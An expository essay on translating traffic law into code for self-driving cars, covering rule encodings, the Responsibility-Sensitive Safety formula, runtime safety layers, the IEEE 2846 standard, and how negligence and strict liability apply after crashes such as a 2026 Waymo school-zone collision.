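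Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, published two studies that show how far encoding can get, one from Australia and one from Germany. In the Australian study, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. Their encoding has three parts:

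- **Ban:** the driver must not overtake.
- **Exception:** if the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can safely overtake, the driver may overtake.
- **Priority:** the exception defeats the ban.

On a straight, empty road, both conditions of the exception are true. The exception then permits what the ban prohibits, and the permission prevails because the exception has priority. Just before the crest of a hill, the driver has no clear view, so the exception does not apply and the ban stands. If the engineer left out the priority, the program would derive neither the permission nor the prohibition on the straight, empty road, because the logic never derives contradictory results.

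This neatly handles an exception that the statute states, but it doesn't define "can safely overtake". The encoding treats that phrase as a single true-or-false condition, which the checking program has to evaluate by comparing the situation with a calculated threshold.

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their encoding on 40 overtaking manoeuvres, five in each of eight traffic scenarios. In each scenario, two manoeuvres were plainly legal or illegal and three were borderline. Ordinary drivers and domain experts who judged the same manoeuvres agreed with the program about legality 84% of the time in the clear cases and 59% of the time in the borderline ones. They agreed with it about why a manoeuvre was illegal 86% and 59% of the time, respectively.

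Tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question, so 59% mostly confirms that the borderline cases were borderline, as Bhuiyan and colleagues say. The 84% is less reassuring, because it means about one judgement in six went against the program in cases the researchers had designed to be obvious. Nobody can tell from the test which side was wrong because, as they point out, only the courts in Australia can interpret the rules authoritatively.

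At least one error in the encoding is clear without a court ruling. Rule 141 lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on its left if that is safe. The printed code permits this only if the driver can pass safely in a marked lane, a condition that the statute attaches to a different exception, for multi-lane roads. On a street without marked lanes, a car that followed the code would therefore not pass a stopped vehicle even when Queensland law allowed it.

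Researchers have since used this logic to control what machines do, rather than only to check it. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to constrain a robot's motion planner, blocking illegal actions before the robot carries them out. Errors in the encoding are then more serious because they change the robot's behavior.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

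Rule 140 contains its own exception, but other exceptions come from elsewhere in the law, and a programmer who reads only the traffic code will not find them. In *Formalisation Memories*, Qiu, Lu and Schafer (2024) imagine a police officer who finds a car outside a school with a bomb counting down on the back seat. The officer can prevent a disaster only by driving the car away fast. The Highway Code's rule against speeding has no exception for this, but the general criminal law on necessity would override the ban.

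The bomb scenario is far-fetched, but developers do have to choose how the software handles exceptions. It could refuse them all, let a human override the limit, or try to recognise exceptions by itself. Qiu and colleagues note that developers have little guidance on which to choose or on how much of the wider law to encode.

Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, also conclude that an exhaustive list of exceptions is impossible. They add a catch-all condition for abnormal situations, which either a listed exception or the car's own justification at the time can satisfy. As in their work on junctions, a second program judges the violation afterwards. The encoded rules can therefore allow for unforeseen situations, but only by leaving that program the hardest question, which is whether to accept the car's justification.

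### Prakken's three designs

Prakken compared three ways to build a car that conforms to law of this kind. In the first, which he calls *regimentation*, engineers design the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and verify this before it goes on the road. This suits situations the engineers can foresee, but in a complex environment they cannot predict everything the car will encounter, so checking in advance has limited value. At the time, developers usually tested cars against playbooks of scenarios, and Prakken relayed a warning that these scenarios could reflect an incomplete or oversimplified version of the law without anyone noticing.

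In the second, the car learns lawful behaviour from a large number of examples. This could help with vague terms, since the car might learn what a reasonable gap is without anyone defining it. But training doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour, and engineers still need an explicit statement of the law to test the car against.

In the third design, the car stores a formal version of the law and uses it to reason about whether its next action would be lawful. Prakken thought that AI and law researchers had essentially solved the problem of representing conflicting rules and their priorities, so this design can handle both conflicts and listed exceptions. But it cannot recognise when a new situation calls for a new exception, and it has no good way to decide what counts as "danger" or "impeding traffic".

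Prakken doubted that a program could fill that gap by learning from court decisions. It would need a stable set of relevant factors, many decided cases and little inconsistency between them, and the Dutch case law on traffic accidents doesn't meet those requirements. The decisions also depend on local details. In one case, the court took into account that Amsterdam cyclists commonly have no lights on at night.

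Whichever design engineers choose, Prakken argues that they need a formal specification of the law, because a single rule rarely determines what is lawful. Dutch drivers must keep right, but not in a motorway traffic jam, and not if an official tells them otherwise. He shows how software could convert these three rules and their priorities into one: keep right unless you are in a motorway jam, an official has told you not to, or another exception applies. The car can rely on this rule only if it lists every exception. Prakken's worked example does not list them all, and ends with three dots and a note in place of the rest.

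### Looking for one agreed reading

In the German study in the same proceedings, Westhofen and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company. They identified more than 160 German traffic rules relevant to highway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only defined terms.

They formalised about 69 of the 111 rules (62%) completely. The other 42 or so depended on terms that they could define only partly or not at all. There were fewer than 60 such terms among the more than 600 in the rules, and about half of them couldn't be fully defined because they were vague legal concepts.

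One troublesome word was "generally". German law requires a driver to keep a distance that is *generally* large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly. The lawyers took this to mean that some cases need individual decisions, so no list of exceptions could be complete. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the rule. One detects when a car has certainly complied, and it excuses only vehicles in a convoy. The other detects when a car has certainly broken the rule, and it applies only above 10 m/s (36 km/h), because cars moving off after a stop may be closer together. If a car follows too closely at 8 m/s and is not in a convoy, neither version determines whether it complied.

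This represents doubtful cases more accurately than a formula that always answers true or false, but the planner must still decide how to act in them. Westhofen and colleagues prioritise ensuring that a lawyer would agree whenever the system classifies something as lawful. A car that acted only on such classifications would treat every doubtful manoeuvre as forbidden, which may be sensible for following distances but could leave it waiting behind an obstacle.

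Westhofen and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the *congruence problem*. Two parties' readings are congruent if every term they share refers to the same things for both. For example, an engineer may train a perception system on images of wheeled road vehicles, while the lawyer who explained the distance rule took "vehicle" to include rail vehicles. The car could then behave unlawfully near a tram even though the formula contained no mistake. Each handover between lawyers, requirements engineers, programmers and testers is another chance for a mismatch. Westhofen and colleagues concluded from their experience that perfect congruence "will not be achievable" for traffic rules, even under the simplifying assumption that the lawyers all agreed.

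Companies can also interpret the same rule differently without misunderstanding it. The Highway Code's rule 152 advises drivers to go slowly and carefully where there are likely to be "pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars". Taken literally, it applies only where all three are present, so a car could speed past children playing between parked cars if there were no cyclists. Qiu and colleagues think "and" should very clearly mean "or" here, but they argue that a manufacturer could defend the literal reading because courts resolve ambiguities in criminal law in favour of the accused.

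That defence looks weak for Rule 152, which uses "should", because only the Code's "must" rules have legal backing, as Collenette and colleagues note. Qiu and colleagues also predict that cars with different encodings are likely to collide, since they can't reason about each other's interpretations as human drivers do. This seems overstated, because a modern ADS forecasts several possible paths for each nearby vehicle and doesn't need to know which rules that vehicle follows. But they are right on the more basic point that two competent teams can encode the same sentence differently, and that it isn't always possible to tell from the text alone which encoding is right.

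### Different rules across borders

A self-driving car that crosses a border needs a new set of encoded rules. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is operating. Human drivers adapt well to a new country's rules. Qiu and colleagues observe that a German needs only a short period of adjustment to drive a German car in Britain.

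The usual engineering solution to differences in national traffic law is to keep the rules in a separate module and swap it at the border. Collenette and colleagues built their program this way, and Sartor and Wyner propose the same. This works as long as the rest of the car can supply the facts that the new rules depend on. Dutch law forbids drivers to cut across military columns and motorised funeral processions, so a car entering the Netherlands needs to be able to recognise a funeral procession, an ability that a new rule module can't provide.

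The order of priority among traffic rules may also differ between countries. Bhuiyan and colleagues criticise an early rulebook, which drew on British and Singaporean law, because its rules would need a different order elsewhere. Even identically worded rules may need different code, since courts outside Texas are free to read the lane-keeping rule more strictly than the court did in *Leming v. Texas*. Exceptions from general criminal law also vary between countries, and Qiu and colleagues see little political will to harmonise all of this in the detail that software needs.

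### Choosing the threshold openly

A good reply to the complaint about vagueness is that human drivers also apply some threshold when they judge whether a gap is safe, but nobody can inspect it, and it varies from driver to driver and from day to day. An engineer has to write the threshold down, so a regulator can read it, test it and ask for a different one.

Prakken proposed that a developer could adopt a policy that keeps the car within the meaning of a vague legal term, without having to capture that meaning in full. For "keep right as much as possible", the policy could be a required position in the lane or a set of test cases that the car has to pass. Prakken suggested that industry and government develop such standards together, perhaps drawing on the guidelines that insurers use to settle liability among themselves. He expected the approach to be harder to apply to broad provisions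 such as the ban on causing danger.

Automated enforcement already uses thresholds of this kind. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). After the speed-limit experiment, the researchers recommended that a body set standards for automated enforcement and that anyone be able to examine the code. They also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide details that seem minor.

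*When logic lays down the law* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the rules on tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. It found that these rules were often unclear, which left programmers rather than legislators to decide what was lawful. It argues that laws enforced by computers should be as precise as a mathematical text, and considers making the algorithm the official law. That could work for a rule on following distance, but it would work badly for a provision like the Dutch ban on endangering traffic, which is useful because it covers conduct that nobody foresaw.

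The standards may also be hard to agree on. Qiu and colleagues doubt that national standards bodies have the expertise or resources to prescribe how to encode laws that keep changing. They propose shared libraries instead, modelled on translators' databases of past translations. Each entry would pair a piece of legal text with its encoding, and could include a rival encoding and the reasons for it. Regulators and other developers could then see disagreements, though someone would still have to resolve them.

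An openly stated threshold therefore largely answers the charge that engineers are secretly adding their own judgements to the law. It doesn't address unlisted exceptions, and it can go out of date. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* notes that the UK set a maximum design speed of 30 mph in its legal definition of a moped in 1977 and has revised the figure more than once since. When lawmakers change a number, developers can at least update their systems from the legal text.

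A court is less predictable, because it may choose a different threshold after the event. A regulator might review the 11 m motorway gap from the autobahn formula and raise no objection, but a judge could still find it too short after a crash. The car's log would then be evidence both that it had kept to its encoded rule throughout the trip and that it had been driving too close.

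## Defining fault by a safety formula

Developers would face less uncertainty if everyone agreed before a crash on what counts as fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such a definition in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines mathematically when a vehicle is responsible for a collision. Engineers can then try to build a car that is never responsible under that definition. RSS formalizes one interpretation of the duty of care, whereas Rizaldi and Althoff had started from the traffic code.

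Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ruled out promising that a car will never crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. They also doubted that test driving could show a car was safe enough. They put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours and wanted machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

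RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when another road user fails to yield. A driver should also take care where the view is blocked, and avoid a crash whenever possible without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The simplest case has two cars in a single lane. As in the autobahn formula of Maierhofer and colleagues, the safe distance is the smallest gap that still keeps the cars apart once both have braked to a stop. RSS also allows for the rear car speeding up before it responds:

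d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car must brake at b_min or harder, and the front car is assumed to brake no harder than b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

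| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·t | Travel at the current speed before the rear car responds | 15 m |
| a·t²/2 | Extra travel if it was speeding up | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) | Rear car's braking distance, from 31 m/s | 120.1 m |
| v_f²/(2·b_max) | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 56.3 m |
| d | Safe distance | about 79 m |

That is 2.6 seconds of travel, and about seven times the 11 m that the autobahn formula allowed at the same speed. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear car. If the rear car's guaranteed braking rises from 4 m/s² to 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to 39 m, and at 8 m/s² it falls to 19 m. A car following at 45 m would be too close under the 4 m/s² setting but far enough back under the 6 m/s² setting.

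Here too, the result depends on who sets the parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values open and argue that regulators should set them, because each one is an assumption that drivers may make about other people. They also say that setting no upper limit on how hard the front car might brake would prevent a normal flow of traffic, because the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. In the example, that would require a gap of 135 m.

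### From an unsafe gap to fault

A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance, but that alone puts no one at fault. A vehicle is *responsible* for a collision if it failed to make its *proper response*. The rear car's proper response is to accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not move off while the gap is unsafe.

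A proof by induction shows that a car that always responds properly never hits the car in front. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, and the cars can't be touching while the gap stays safe. At the moment the gap starts to become unsafe, it equals the safe distance, which is by definition enough for the rear car to respond and stop. The cars therefore can't collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. From either state, the same reasoning applies to the rest of the trip.

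When several vehicles are nearby, the car works out its proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up to get away from a tailgater. If it did, a car with a tailgater behind and a braking lorry ahead would be required to speed up and brake at the same time.

RSS handles sideways movement in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines how each car must respond. If a car in the next lane drifts towards a self-driving car alongside it, the two are already too close lengthwise, so the drifting car has to stop moving sideways. If it doesn't, it is responsible for any collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user responded properly.

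The definition also applies to the car in front, which must not brake harder than b_max once the gap is unsafe. Suppose that in the example it brakes at 9 m/s² because a child has run into the road. It stops within 50 m, and a car that started 79 m behind and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it, but the driver who braked for the child would be responsible. The fifth rule softens this odd result by requiring a car to take evasive action, if it can, once another road user has responded improperly. The rear car would stop 54 m short of the front car if it braked at 8 m/s², so it would also be responsible if it didn't.

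Florida's courts judge such crashes without using a set braking rate. According to D'Amato and colleagues, the courts presume that the rear driver was negligent, but the driver can rebut this by showing, for example, that the car in front stopped unexpectedly. Whether a stop was unexpected depends on the circumstances, and a child in the road could make hard braking reasonable.

Under RSS, nobody is clearly responsible for some collisions. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance towards a stalled van that it can't see. The leading car swerves round the van at the last moment, and the follower hits the van because another car beside it leaves no room to swerve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reason that the follower could assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader behaved improperly but was not in the collision, and a court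 would still have to decide who pays for the damage to the van.

RSS protects pedestrians less than some laws do. If someone steps out against a red light when a car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, whereas in the Netherlands its owner might still have to pay. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also seem to make an error in their treatment of pedestrians. They put the safe distance in front of a person running at 10 km/h at roughly 15 m, but their parameters appear to give about 5 m. A car that crossed 10 m in front of the runner would be at fault under the first figure but not the second.

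Other researchers have found ambiguities in the RSS definition of fault, which depends on the moment when a situation became dangerous. The RSS paper still calls this the "blame time" in places. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that, because of delays, this moment could differ between the two cars in a collision, and that it is not obvious that every accident has one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS for expressing its rules as equations of motion without also stating them in logic, so that nobody can derive their consequences or check them for consistency.

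### Legal safety, checked while driving

Althoff's group in Munich took a related approach that relies on a run-time monitor. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, a doctoral dissertation, defines a plan as *legally safe* if it is provably free of collisions whatever other road users do, as long as they behave legally. The car's ordinary planner proposes a route, and the monitor, which Pek calls a safety layer, verifies it in repeated cycles:

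1. The safety layer predicts every place that nearby road users could legally reach, allowing for errors in measuring their position and speed.
2. It finds how long the car can follow its intended plan before it might lose its last safe way out.
3. From that point it computes a *fail-safe plan*, which brakes or swerves clear of all those places and ends in a state that the car can safely maintain, such as standing still in a safe area.
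4. If it finds a fail-safe plan in time, the car drives the verified part of the intended plan. Otherwise the car carries out the fail-safe plan from the previous cycle.

This proof is inductive too. The car starts in a safe state, such as parked. Each cycle either produces a new fail-safe plan or keeps the old one, which still works because it already allowed for everything that others could legally do. The safety layer doesn't depend on how the ordinary planner works, so it can also supervise a neural network. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) presents the technique as a way to ensure that self-driving cars do not cause collisions.

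Pek tested the safety layer 127 times over two days in August 2018 with a BMW 7 Series on a closed test site. The physical obstacles were foam dummies, and all moving vehicles and pedestrians were simulated by the car's computer. Some tests used a deliberately bad planner that produced random plans. One plan accelerated the car to about 10 m/s without reacting to a foam car in its path. After seven seconds the safety layer's plan took over, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy. In another test, at about 13 m/s, the car swerved into the next lane and then stopped.

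Pek also tried the method on a program that had learned to drive by trial and error, in ten simulated motorway scenarios with about 50 other vehicles each. With the safety layer on, the program never crashed and averaged 17.3 m/s against a target of 19.5. With the layer off, it crashed in nine of the ten. The comparison somewhat overstates the safety layer's benefit, because the program had trained with it on and so never had to learn to avoid collisions. Pek reports that the method did not make the car overly cautious in recorded city traffic.

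These tests are good evidence that the safety layer can run in a real car and override a bad plan. They provide little evidence about its main assumption, that other drivers obey traffic rules, because no human driver was on the track to break one. Pek assumes, for instance, that other drivers keep to the speed limit and don't move into lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Many drivers in the German highway recordings broke the speed limit. A speeding car can reach places that the prediction leaves out, and so can a driver who crosses the centre line to get round a stalled van.

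Pek concludes from the proof that if a collision occurs, another road user must have broken the traffic rules. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle who was at fault, because the violation may not have contributed to the crash.

### Objections to the formulas

Neither RSS nor legal safety binds a court. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the duty of care as open to interpretation, with norms that change over time and that courts gradually clarify through precedent. A fixed formula can't follow those changes by itself. Its defenders can reply that regulators would set and revise the parameters, but that works only if they do. However rigorous the proof, a company that picks its own braking figures has only written down its own view of what care requires.

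Both methods also depend on detecting what is on the road. Pek allows for uncertainty about the position of a vehicle the sensors have detected, but not for a vehicle they have missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that missed objects can cause crashes for which the car is to blame. They propose taking a majority vote of three separate sensing systems on whether a situation is dangerous, so that the car goes wrong only if at least two of them fail together. If each system misses a danger with probability p per hour, and falsely reports one equally often, the chance of a combined error is at most 6·c·p². The factor c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would by coincidence.

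With p at one in 100,000 and independent failures (c = 1), the bound is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the target of one in a billion. But if a single cause always disabled two systems at once, c would be 100,000 and the bound would rise to 6 in 100,000, so the vote would provide no benefit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue plausibly that cameras, radar and lidar fail in different ways, but they don't measure c, so the guarantee depends partly on an estimate of how sensors fail in bad weather.

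The proofs also assume limits on what other road users do. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that the proper response works only if others behave within a prescribed range. Human drivers rely on similar assumptions, since anyone who planned for the worst that every other driver could do would never drive.

Large gaps are a practical problem because other drivers fill them. If a 5 m car moves into the middle of the 79 m gap, it leaves the self-driving car about 37 m. Driving 2 m/s slower than the traffic, the self-driving car needs about 21 seconds to restore the gap, and another driver may move in before then. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible for any collision that follows, but the self-driving car still has to keep dropping back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of driving. In another example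 at the same speed, they treat a 45 m gap as larger than drivers normally keep on a highway.

A regulator could shrink the gap by choosing less cautious parameters, but the assumptions would then be less likely to hold. D'Amato and colleagues consider the RSS distance "considerably greater than the legal duty of care", because it is meant to guarantee that no collision happens. A car that keeps this distance has therefore met its duty, and one that follows more closely may have met it too. They add that too large a safety margin can rule out evasive manoeuvres that would have prevented a crash.

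D'Amato and colleagues also point out that RSS does not specifically address cases where obeying the traffic code conflicts with avoiding harm. The stalled van is a milder example of this gap. Under RSS, a car that waits behind the van for an hour responds properly the whole time, and if a motorcyclist rides into the back of the queue, the motorcyclist is responsible. RSS can also help an engineer judge whether going round the van is safe. For example, the car might pass the van at 8 m/s while an oncoming car approaches at 20 m/s. With the same response time and acceleration as before, and braking of 4 m/s² for the car in the wrong lane and 3 m/s² for the oncoming one, RSS requires about 98 m between them. That distance is irrelevant to whether the car may legally cross the double line.

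### What became of the proposed standard

Intel tried to turn this kind of model into an industry standard. According to *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards, approved the project and chose Intel's Jack Weast to lead it. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety gains traction worldwide* presented the project, with the working title "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making", as evidence of progress for RSS.

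The IEEE 2846 standard (IEEE, 2022) is narrower. It sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when they build safety models. These might include how hard the car ahead could brake. Developers can choose a model other than RSS. The scope statement on the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*) excludes errors of perception and prediction and disclaims any guarantee that the whole system is safe. Complying with IEEE 2846 is therefore not the same as being blameless under RSS, let alone in court.

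Work on the standard has continued without its original sponsor leading it. The group published a guide to applying the standard, IEEE 3321, in April 2025. In a May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, IEEE 2846a, that covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. The interim chair came from Waymo, and the eight voting members included Nvidia, Aurora and Zoox but not Mobileye or Intel. Regulators attended only occasionally, as observers.

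Mobileye said only that regulators were "looking at RSS" as a tool for defining safe driving, not that they had adopted it. In March 2026 the German certification body TÜV SÜD issued a formal recommendation for Mobileye under the European Union's rules on automated vehicles, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system for Level 4 autonomy*. The recommendation does not make the RSS formula a legal test of fault, because it concerned the company's safety management system, which is how it organises and oversees its safety work.

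## Whether an obedient car or its maker can still be liable

A court deciding who pays after a crash will apply ordinary civil law. Even if the car broke no traffic rule, its maker or owner may have to pay because a jury finds that they were careless, or because the claim is of a kind that doesn't require carelessness.

### The traffic code as a minimum

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. In California, breaking a traffic rule can create a presumption of breach. *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires jurors to find negligence if the claimant proves that the defendant violated a law and that the violation was a substantial factor in causing the harm, unless the defendant had an excuse.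 The judge first decides whether the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim.

Obeying the law does not rule out negligence, so jurors who find no violation must still decide whether the defendant was negligent on other grounds. The notes to the instruction quote a 2010 ruling that "compliance with the law does not prove the absence of negligence".

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, also gives more weight to breaking a law than to obeying it. Section 14 treats an unexcused violation as negligence, and section 15 lists the excuses, one of which applies when obeying would have created a greater risk of physical harm. Under section 16, obedience is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have taken further precautions. However, nobody is negligent under that section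 for omitting a precaution that would have required breaking a statute. Under that rule, keeping the car behind the stalled van instead of crossing the double line would not in itself be negligent, but the car's operator might still be negligent for failing to send help.

In states that follow the Uniform Vehicle Code, the traffic code itself includes a duty of care towards pedestrians, which, as D'Amato and colleagues point out, applies "notwithstanding other provisions of this chapter". A driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian has therefore broken the code, even with a green light and at a legal speed. If an engineer encoded every specific rule but left out this duty because nobody could formalise "due care", the car could follow every encoded rule and still commit an infraction.

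California's courts have defined part of the wider duty, and the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) collects their rulings. Drivers must expect to meet people at any point in the street, even when they are within the speed limit (1931) or dazzled by the sun (1934). The second ruling is a problem for an ADS that relies on cameras. In *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles* (1959), the court ruled that a careful driver may have to swerve. Justice Lillie described how a police car hit a ten-year-old boy who was cycling about halfway along a residential block.

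### A green light and a visible pedestrian

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction at 30 mph, below the limit, with a green light. A pedestrian has started to cross against the signal and is in plain view from 60 m away. With a response time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs just under 20 m to stop. But its planner gives way only to pedestrians who have priority, and its emergency check doesn't react until the pedestrian is 15 m away. The car hits the pedestrian at about 18 mph. Its log records a green light, a legal speed, the correct lane and hard braking.

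The pedestrian broke a specific rule, but the car did not. Even so, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023) would instruct a Californian jury that even someone with right of way "must use reasonable care to avoid an accident". The rulings behind this instruction allow a driver who reaches a junction first to assume that others will obey the law, which helps the defendant up to a point. But a driver with right of way may not "proceed blindly in disregard of an obvious danger", and a person already in the road is an obvious danger. A careful driver would have had 40 m to spare, so the jury would probably find negligence.

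The car's obedience would still help the defendant. If the car had run a red light, the claimant could have used the violation to raise a presumption of negligence, and the defendant would have had to justify the violation. Because the car obeyed the signal, the claimant has to prove carelessness by other means, probably using the car's own sensor data. The defendant can also use the car's log as evidence of care, although here it records how long the pedestrian was visible before the car reacted.

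Obedience can also reduce the defendant's share of the fault. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 710. Duties of Care for Pedestrians and Drivers in Crosswalk* (2025), pedestrians must take reasonable care for their own safety and may not suddenly leave the kerb. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If jurors valued the injury at $1 million and put 60% of the fault on the pedestrian, the defendant would pay $400,000. If the car had run a red light and hit someone crossing lawfully, its operator would probably pay the whole sum.

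Breaking a traffic rule doesn't always settle liability either. In a 1980 case, a California court refused to treat motorists as automatically negligent for a technical violation of a pedestrian's right of way, because they had driven reasonably and she had not taken care for her own safety.

If a parked lorry hides the pedestrian until the car is 15 m away, no driver doing 30 mph could stop in time. The case then depends largely on whether 30 mph was a careful speed for that street.

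### The crash outside a Santa Monica school

A similar question arose in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A driverless Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit when a nine-year-old girl came out quickly from between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit.

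According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a peer-reviewed model suggested that a human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. These figures are good evidence about the car's reactions, and McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a teaching article, suggests that they could persuade a jury that Waymo was not negligent.

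But the comparison takes the car's approach speed as given. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car going just under 16 mph in the same distance. So, on Waymo's rounded figures, the car might not have touched her if it had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet. A jury could decide that reasonable care required this, even though the speed limit allowed the car to go faster.

The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation five days after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation is meant to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Investigators planned to examine more than obedience to speed limits.

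The answer may depend on a detail that the two agencies describe differently. NHTSA's notice said the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, near several other double-parked vehicles. The NTSB, which had video, later described a queue of cars waiting at a stop sign and said the girl got out of the last one. Parents double-parking outside a school are a fairly clear sign that children may step into the road, and a clearer one than a queue at a stop sign, though a careful driver might still slow down for the queue at 8:30 on a school morning.

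### When the owner or insurer pays regardless

Some countries hold someone liable for a crash even if nobody drove carelessly. In Germany, that person is the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025), a dissertation on liability for self-driving vehicles, examines the narrow exceptions. The keeper is not liable for force majeure, meaning an outside event that was both extraordinary and unavoidable. The keeper can also avoid liability if someone used the vehicle without permission, unless the keeper's carelessness made that possible. The law caps the total damages.

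A pedestrian crossing on red is an ordinary hazard of traffic, so the German keeper would be liable in the green-light example even if a lorry had hidden the pedestrian and the car could not have stopped. The pedestrian's own carelessness could reduce the damages, but generally not if the pedestrian was under ten, because German law doesn't hold children that young responsible for their part in an accident with a moving car.

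Obeying traffic law matters more in Germany when two vehicles collide. The court then weighs how much each vehicle contributed to the accident, and a keeper can avoid paying the other side by showing that even an ideal driver could not have prevented it. Schwartz considers several benchmarks for applying this test to a machine, including the traffic regulations, a human driver and the average technical system, and develops a standard that combines human and technical elements. An ideal driver does more than follow the traffic code, so a log showing no violations wouldn't be enough by itself.

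Germany kept owners strictly liable when it legalised automated driving in 2017. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues report in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles* that the reform also raised the liability limits, and that owners could pass some of the cost to the manufacturer. In China, they report, the rules vary by place. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a fully driverless vehicle pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer if there was a defect. Wuhan and the Pudong district of Shanghai tend to make the operating company liable.

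In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, including the occupants. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. It can pay less if the injured person was careless, and can limit what it owes a policyholder who tampered with the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

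An injured person in Britain still has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, which gives an obedient car some protection. If a pedestrian ran out from behind a lorry, the insurer could argue that the pedestrian was the only cause. That argument would probably fail in the green-light example, since the Act also applies when the vehicle only partly caused the accident.

Under these laws, someone can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. In Germany, the keeper of a car that provably obeyed every rule could still owe money to a pedestrian it hit. Rizaldi and Althoff's paper was about collisions between two cars, where German law gives more weight to how each vehicle behaved.

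### Claims that the car is a defective product

An injured person can also sue the manufacturer under product liability law. Cowan (2026), a lawyer for injured people, explains how this works in California in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*. A design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. It may also be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and under this test the burden of proof can shift to the manufacturer. The injured person can also claim that a particular car was faulty, for example because a sensor was miscalibrated, or that the manufacturer failed to warn people about known limitations.

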